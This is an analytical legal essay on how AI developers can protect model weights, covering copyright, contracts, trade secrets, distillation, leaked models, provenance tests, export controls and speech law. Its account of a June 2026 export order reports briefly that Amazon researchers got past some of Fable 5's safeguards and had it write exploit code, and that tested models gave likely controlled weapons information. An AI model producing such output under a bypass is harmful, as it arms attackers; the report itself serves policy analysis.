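Copyright would be the most useful right for a developer, because it applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence. But Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that US law probably gives developers no copyright in their weights.

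US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, according to a Penn Libraries guide, a federal appeals court refused protection for a work whose listed author was an AI tool called the "Creativity Machine". The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of people who write prompts, comparing a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method but a program sets every weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a very long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

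Developers could reply that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand. A comparison with photography may help developers more. A photographer doesn't place each grain of the image, but in 1884 the Supreme Court accepted a photograph as the photographer's work because of choices about pose, costume and light. Engineers also make many choices, but they can't picture the trillion weights that result, even roughly, as a photographer can picture the photograph.

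Whether copyright protects model weights is still unsettled. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, found no US decision by mid-2026 that squarely established such protection. It also considers patents on the weights themselves unlikely.

European law has a separate right for databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* examines whether weights qualify. The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that this right protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training looks more like creating. British copyright law could be more favourable to developers. Since 1988 it has recognised some computer-generated works and treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, though the government has considered abolishing this rule.

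The doubt about copyright also weakens the legal protection of encrypted weights. US law forbids breaking digital locks only when they protect copyrighted works, so a developer might have to argue that the locked package also contained ordinary code, which copyright covers.

### A contract binds the people who agreed to it

A developer without copyright can still restrict its customers by contract, but the contract binds only those customers. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a rival trains on them, the rival has broken no contract. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought its transcripts of Claude from resellers, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

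Open-weight licences are harder to enforce if nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights. Ordinary open-source licences are enforceable partly through copyright. A person who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the code, and any further copying is infringement. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. Without copyright in the weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them. The developer could still sue someone who clicked "accept", but probably not someone who got the file from that person.

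Even a customer who did agree may have a defence, called preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract claims are state-law claims. Several cases about copying from websites bear on this:

- In *Genius v. Google*, the website Genius tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying song lyrics, which it didn't own. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the claim was equivalent to a copyright claim and therefore preempted, as Perkins Coie explains.
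- In 2024, a California federal judge reached a similar result when X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling its users' posts, according to JD Supra.
- Reddit did better against Anthropic. Another federal judge found that its claims weren't preempted and sent the case back to state court. Reddit had alleged that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance, Mondaq reports.

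Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* concludes from the X case that any contract term limiting the use of data a company doesn't own appears to be at risk. AI developers' terms limit the use of model outputs, which the developers don't own. OpenAI assigns any rights it has in an output to the customer, and Anthropic does so if the customer complies with its terms, though probably neither company has any rights to assign.

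Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on training rival models than bans on harmful uses. A ban on competition looks much more like a private copyright law, whereas a ban on impersonating people protects something other than the right to copy, and judges will have good reasons to uphold it.

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, argue that the companies' terms matter more in practice, because companies can use them to settle or sidestep many legal questions on their own. Both views can be right. A company can close an account without going to court, and most customers would rather keep their accounts than test the law, though the threat of closure only works on people who need an account.

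By early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They suspect that developers fear a ruling that such terms are enforceable. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from other people's websites, often against those websites' terms, so the ruling could hurt them more than it helped.

### Is distillation theft of a secret?

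Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Beck Reed Riden) that unpublished weights easily fit this definition. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, or who uses it with reason to know that someone else acquired it that way. But it is legal to work out the secret independently or by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works.

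A distiller could claim to be doing that. Tishler thinks a court could easily disagree, because of *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

Distillation differs from the scraping in Compulife, where a bot copied a large part of a secret database. A distiller collects answers that the model generates on request, and never obtains the weights. A developer would have to persuade the court that the model's ability is itself the secret, even though the developer sells that ability to the public.

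Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a customer who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation can't claim to be reverse engineering. This is also uncertain, because the federal statute lists breach of a duty of secrecy as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and a promise not to train a rival model isn't a promise to keep anything secret. The statute also lists misrepresentation, which seems more promising for developers. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false names would struggle to defend this as legitimate reverse engineering.

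Courts have yet to decide whether extracting data from a generative AI service is theft of trade secrets or breach of contract. A lawsuit from February 2025 alleged both, and Rutgers expected it to test the question, but more than a year later Tishler knew of no published decision directly on point. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. A US judgment might have little effect on them anyway. Tishler told the *New York Times* that much of this conduct happens outside the United States and would be hard to address in a US court, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

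That reason for not suing doesn't apply between American companies. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other companies' AI to validate your own. If that's true, a company would need to be very sure of its own training data before suing over distillation.

A copyright ruling in the autumn of 2026 doesn't help developers much either. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) summarises the result as a finding that this wasn't fair use. But people had written that material, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it wasn't deciding a generative AI case.

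### Two leaks by people with permission

Information stops being a trade secret once it is widely known. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to order Andrew Bunner to stop posting a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, because so many people had already copied it that the information was probably no longer secret. The owner can still sue whoever first leaked a secret, if it can identify them, but a lawsuit can't make the information secret again.

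Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights, for non-commercial research, to people whose applications it approved. A week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download all four sizes of the model, about 220 GB in total. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its release strategy.

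Meta then sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A company that sends such a notice declares that it believes in good faith that the material infringes copyright. The website usually removes the material promptly, because doing so protects it from liability. If the person who posted it objects, the website can restore it after about two weeks unless the company sues. Nobody has to decide whether the copyright exists unless there is a lawsuit, so a company with a doubtful copyright can still get a file removed. The notices couldn't remove copies that people were passing directly to one another, and the model stayed available. Meta isn't known to have sued anyone over the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 to the public and allowed commercial use.

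In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models, which Mistral had based on Llama 2. The leaked version was quantised, but people could still run it and convert it back to a higher-precision format. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

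Mensch also said that the file carried a watermark. If a developer puts a different hidden mark in each customer's copy, it can tell whose copy leaked. This may deter customers who know about the mark, but the developer still can't recall the weights after a leak.

Both companies had to trust more people than they might have thought. Suppose each person with access has a 0.3% chance of leaking the file. With 1,000 approved researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A company with 20 customers also has to trust 1,000 people if 50 employees at each customer can reach the file. A frontier model's developer would do better to send licensed hosts only an encrypted file.

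### Pangu, Kimi and the question of descent

Developers also argue about whether one model was derived from another. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group compared how widely the weights in each layer of the two models were spread around their average, and found a correlation of 0.927.

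Huawei's AI laboratory denied basing Pangu on further training of another company's model. It said it had developed Pangu independently on its own Ascend chips and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. A reply on GitHub, attributed to Pangu's developers, reported that the same test gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 for other pairs of models, including models from different companies. If those figures are right, the 0.927 correlation is weak evidence that Pangu was derived from another model. The spread of the weights tends to rise and fall with depth in similar ways in many models, so their curves will correlate even if the models have no common origin.

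An anonymous author who claimed to have worked on Pangu then published a long account of copying inside Huawei. Nobody has publicly confirmed the account, and the dispute ended without a court case or an independent finding. Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under the permissive Apache licence, so Huawei could have legally built on it by keeping the required notices. The legal stakes were therefore smaller than the public row suggested, and the accusation was more damaging to Huawei's claim that it could train a competitive model from scratch on Chinese chips.

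The coding company Cursor was in the opposite position, because it had built on someone else's model without saying so. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, and a developer soon found evidence that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). The evidence was an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then said that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. Du publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees (VibecodedThis, *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*). The name was better evidence than the tokenizer, because anyone can copy a tokenizer without using the model's weights.

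Moonshot's extra condition covered exactly this case, as cozypet points out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Cursor had reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue the previous November, or about $83 million a month, which is four times the threshold. Its interface displayed only the name "Composer 2".

Moonshot employees deleted their accusations almost at once, and the company announced that Cursor was using K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the base model, according to *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* by deepakness. The companies haven't published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it replaced the condition about displaying the name. No court had to decide whether the condition was enforceable. Public embarrassment got Cursor to name the model within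 days, much faster than a lawsuit, but it works only on companies that care what their customers think.

### How a fingerprint test works

A fingerprint test compares two models' weights or behaviour to judge whether one derives from the other. Zhu and colleagues describe a much more careful version than HonestAGI's in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). It uses the fact that a model's neurons, the small units in each layer, can be in any order. If someone shuffles them and reconnects them to match, the model gives the same answers. The test works like this:

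1. The tester measures how closely each neuron in model A resembles the neuron in the same position in model B.
2. The tester makes 99 copies of model A with its neurons in random orders, and measures how closely each copy resembles model B.
3. If the developers trained the two models separately from random starting weights, A's original order is nothing special, and the chance that it beats all 99 copies is 1 in 100. If B started as a copy of A, neuron 5 in B will still resemble neuron 5 in A, and the original order will win easily.

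In general, the probability of a result at least this good by luck is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, even after a lot of further training. A tester who checks many pairs needs a strict significance threshold, because a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about ten of 210 unrelated pairs as related.

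Someone who wants to hide a copied model can shuffle its neurons too, which defeats this version. The researchers designed another test that first matches neurons by how they respond to the same text. In their experiments, it still detected copies disguised this way, even when individual layers had been retrained from scratch, but it lacks the exact error guarantee. Both tests need the weights of both models, so they work well on open-weight models but can't be used on a suspect model that is available only over a network.

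*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. It checks whether the two models pick the same next token more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. That is good enough to start an investigation, but an accusation needs other evidence, because 5% to 10% of the flagged pairs were unrelated. The models also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Heavy retraining makes a derived model harder to recognise, and unrelated models can look alike if their developers used similar data.

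Shared mistakes can be more convincing evidence of copying than a similarity score. In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 showed that Llama 3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo slips, a skill they had taught their own model using unpublished data, and that it made the same errors as their model. Two members of the Llama 3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

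Tests that compare weights probably won't identify a distilled student as a copy, because the student usually starts from its own initial weights. Even a perfect match proves only that one model was derived from another, which many licences allow. But if an unpublished model's weights were stolen, a match could be very valuable evidence, because the owner never allowed anyone to build on the model and a rival with a derived version would struggle to explain how it got the weights.

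### What happened to Linwei Ding

The best-known US prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training models, but they did not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told investors that it could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

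Ding's lawyer argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

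On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). He wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

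An engineer who took unpublished weights would probably face the same charges. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the engineer had run or shared the model, or that a foreign government was involved. But they would need to identify the engineer and find them in a country that would arrest them. A year in prison may also be a weak deterrent to someone who expects to build a company on a stolen model.

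Recipients abroad are harder to punish. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions could hurt a start-up looking for American investors, but they wouldn't stop a company that already had the weights from running them.

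## Export controls and other public law

Export law can apply before anyone has taken a secret, whereas prosecutions and sanctions come afterwards. It lets a government require a licence before a developer shares a model with foreigners, even if the developer is willing to share it. The United States has tried this twice for AI models. It first issued a general rule about weights, which it never enforced. It later sent a letter to one company, which led that company to switch off its two best models worldwide.

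### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the plans for a machine. Most covered items can go to most countries without a licence. An exporter needs one if the item is on BIS's control list and is restricted for the destination, or if other rules restrict the buyer or the intended use.

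Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the terms that matter for AI models:

- An export is the sending or taking of an item out of the United States. Uploading weights to a server in Frankfurt would be one.
- A release is an act that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, for instance by letting them inspect it.
- A deemed export is a release that happens inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

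A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Suppose a French engineer works for a developer in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If the engineer opens a file of controlled weights, the developer has exported them to France, even though the file never left California. Once the engineer has a green card, opening the file is no longer an export.

BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one because it reveals nothing. Under the same rule, sending securely encrypted technology abroad generally isn't an export, as long as only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. A developer that hosts encrypted weights abroad might therefore not be exporting them until its key server sends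 the key.

Published information falls outside the regulations. A model whose weights anyone may download generally needs no export licence, wherever the person downloading it lives.

BIS can also tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for something no published rule covers. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

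### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time, under the number 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes how the control was meant to work.

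It covered closed weights from any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Grok 4 took about five times that many, and the 21,000 B200s from the earlier calculation would pass 10²⁶ in about 55 days. The rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

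A developer needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world. An exception applied to companies headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights in a facility that met standards for computer security, chip security and staff vetting. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies headquartered elsewhere. Permanent employees of American and allied companies could work with the weights whatever their nationality, so the French engineer could have kept working.

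The control also covered models made abroad with chips based on US technology, including models altered by further training or quantisation, so a foreign host couldn't avoid the control by compressing a model's weights.

This rule was the most direct attempt any government had made to limit who could hold a copy of a frontier model. Its storage conditions would have been useful even among allies, because a thief can target whichever host protects the weights least. But a developer that couldn't get a licence to store its weights in one guarded building in Brazil could have published them to the whole world, including China, without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that law firms and policy analysts have complained about this loophole since the rule came out, and that nobody has found a workable way to close it.

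The threshold was also crude. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the 30 trillion tokens assumed earlier, pretraining took about 1.9×10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. An American company could have built an equivalent closed model, with scores close to Fable 5's on some tests, and sent the weights anywhere.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months under a policy of non-enforcement. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, and confirmed that the agency had never enforced it. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

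### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

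The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes the letter's warning of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A wilful violation of the export rules is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

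Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that, because of one narrow flaw, the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The order also affected customers who used Fable only through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model and advises companies to find every internal tool that called either model in the background. If an American company's sales software called one of them, the company might be making a deemed export whenever a foreign employee used the software.

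On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable for a few more days. There was some logic to this, because the government knew who would be using Mythos.

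Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that exporting either model, including by deemed export, no longer required a licence. Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and quick notice of serious flaws. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

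### Was there an emergency?

Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

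Most outside experts agreed with Anthropic that the problem was minor, though Anthropic had an interest in playing it down. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). If a small, cheap model could do the same job, denying foreigners access to Fable gave very little protection.

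The government may have worried less about what Amazon had found than about someone later finding a broader flaw in Fable's safeguards. Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and such a flaw would have given the public the same ability. That worry would be reasonable, but it applies to every highly capable model with imperfect filters, and officials reportedly had no plans to send similar letters to other companies.

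### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Commerce never published its legal reasoning. The letter cited two provisions, one on interim controls for emerging technologies and one on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Lawyers have used these to reconstruct an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A frontier model is technology that Commerce can control.
2. Letting a foreign person use the model releases that technology.
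3. Foreign military intelligence services might use the model, and the risk is unacceptable.
4. A narrower rule wouldn't stop them, so the licence requirement has to cover every foreign person.

The first premise is fairly strong for the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) objects that technology has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and that the letter never identified one. It also notes that the Diffusion Rule controlled weights but did not address whether a whole model counts as technology. But a model is little more than its weights and architecture, so this second objection may not matter much.

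Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for widely disseminated software. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because Anthropic had disseminated Fable's answers but not the software.

Most of the problems are with the second premise. A customer sends a question and gets a reply, and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Under the 2009 and 2014 BIS opinions on rented computing power, and another from 2011, remote use of software wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

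Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate still hasn't passed, as a sign that BIS lacked power over remote use. The bill is decent evidence of what members of Congress believed, but courts are wary of reading much into a bill that only one chamber has passed, and some of its supporters may have just wanted to remove a doubt. An agency can also change its mind about its own rules, but it normally has to explain why, and Commerce didn't.

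### What distillation adds

Commerce would probably reply that access to a frontier model isn't like access to ordinary cloud software, because a customer can distil the model. On this view, letting Chinese companies use Fable amounts to handing it over slowly. Anthropic's lawyers would have found this argument harder to rebut because the company had itself complained about distillation.

Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

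Anthropic has a second answer, because a distilled student has its own weights and is a substitute for the teacher. The distiller never receives the teacher's technology in the form that Commerce would be controlling. Commerce could say that this makes no practical difference, and for national security it may be right. But the test under the regulations is whether somebody revealed a particular technology, and no rule prohibits helping a foreigner build something similar by answering their questions.

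Even if the argument works for some customers, it doesn't work for most. The February campaigns were spread across so many accounts that the average account collected too little data to train much of a model. A Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to summarise a contract is not extracting the model. The government could reply that distillers hide among such customers, so only a ban on all foreigners would keep them out. But without a way to check nationality, the ban would mainly stop honest foreigners, since distillers with false identities would presumably claim to be American.

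### Treating the answers as the export

Rozenshtein raises another theory that avoids the problem of release. Commerce could treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item. The customer receives the answer, so nobody has to argue about whether the model has been revealed.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case that export controls apply to what AI models produce. The export rules define technology by its content, so a schematic for a missile guidance system is just as controlled if an AI model produced it. In the testing behind the article, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons and military equipment, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information in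 at least one category that would probably need a licence under the separate rules for defence articles. The testers didn't build anything, so they can't say whether the information was right.

On this theory the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which filters to use. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information wouldn't always protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and an answer to one person isn't a publication.

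The theory is quite persuasive when applied to a missile schematic, but it doesn't support Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for the two models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. The theory would also apply to every capable model. A developer would have to classify each answer and find out each user's nationality before replying, and classifying a single document can take an expert hours.

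### Every foreigner, in every country

The military intelligence provision applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for thinking that military intelligence services would want models this good at hacking, but it found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

The other statutes a president might use fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A 2019 order on threats to American communications technology was designed for imports.

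Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software built on Fable and has employees in Canada, brought the only known court test of these powers. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its main claim is that the order went beyond what the export statute and other laws allow. The company had few other arguments available, because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary rules under which courts review federal agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show that the agency had no such power at all or that it violated the Constitution.

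No judge decided the question. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

If a similar case gets further, Commerce will probably win on weights and lose on ordinary use. The government would then keep the part of the order that could most damage American developers. Ordinary customers never had the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. As Rozenshtein points out, these may include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards, and a lasting ban would make it much harder for American companies to hire the people they depend on.

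The government got most of what it wanted without a good legal argument. A company that has a few hours to respond and faces criminal penalties will comply first and litigate later, if at all. On the day Mythos came back, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI is not known to have received a letter. It said that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing who got new models "company by company", with no legal basis or oversight.

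The June order did almost nothing to control copying, because the people it stopped from using the model had never been able to get its weights.

### Are published weights speech?

Export law does not currently restrict published weights. If Congress required developers to get a licence before publishing them, the law would face a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to demand prior permission for speech. Lawyers who debate this question usually start with the example of encryption.

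In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to put it online needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein, finding that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

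Other courts were more sympathetic to the government. In 1996 a federal judge let the State Department block the export of a disk containing encryption code, even though anyone could send abroad a book with the same code printed in it. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting the DVD-decryption program from the Bunner case. The court accepted that the program was speech, but said the law was aimed at what the program did when run. Such a law is valid if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

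The encryption cases support open weights less than people sometimes suggest. They protect code because humans write and read it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

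An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view of language models, arguing that they are models of expression and so have a claim to be pure speech themselves. A law restricting them would then have to pass the strictest constitutional test. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that when ChatGPT names the best Beatle, no human is telling another human anything, since everyone at OpenAI may disagree with the choice. It still accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

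Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger. Reading any idea out of a file of a trillion numbers takes special effort, and most people who download one want to run it. The main reason for doubt is that researchers also share weights to study them, and publishing something can be protected even if the publisher didn't write it. A court could well treat weights like the DVD program, as speech whose function the government may regulate. A licence requirement limited to models that give real help with biological weapons would then be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one covering every model above some amount of computation.

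In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out the procedural protections that film censorship requires. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, it has to go to court and prove its case, and the court has to rule promptly. Under similar rules for model weights, a developer could publish unless the government persuaded a judge within, say, 60 days that the model was too dangerous. A system with these protections would have a decent chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights were speech.

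Lutnick's letter, by contrast, set no deadline for a decision, did not explain any specific danger, and left Anthropic to persuade the same department that had written it.

The protections carry a risk to public safety. The government might have to show a judge classified evidence on a tight schedule, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. A film that a censor wrongly approves can still be withdrawn from cinemas, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A licensing law for weights would need enough testing beforehand that the government already knows the model's abilities when those 60 days begin.

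### Laws that make developers guard their weights

A developer that does not want to share its weights can still lose them through carelessness. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that address this risk.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires for weights | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
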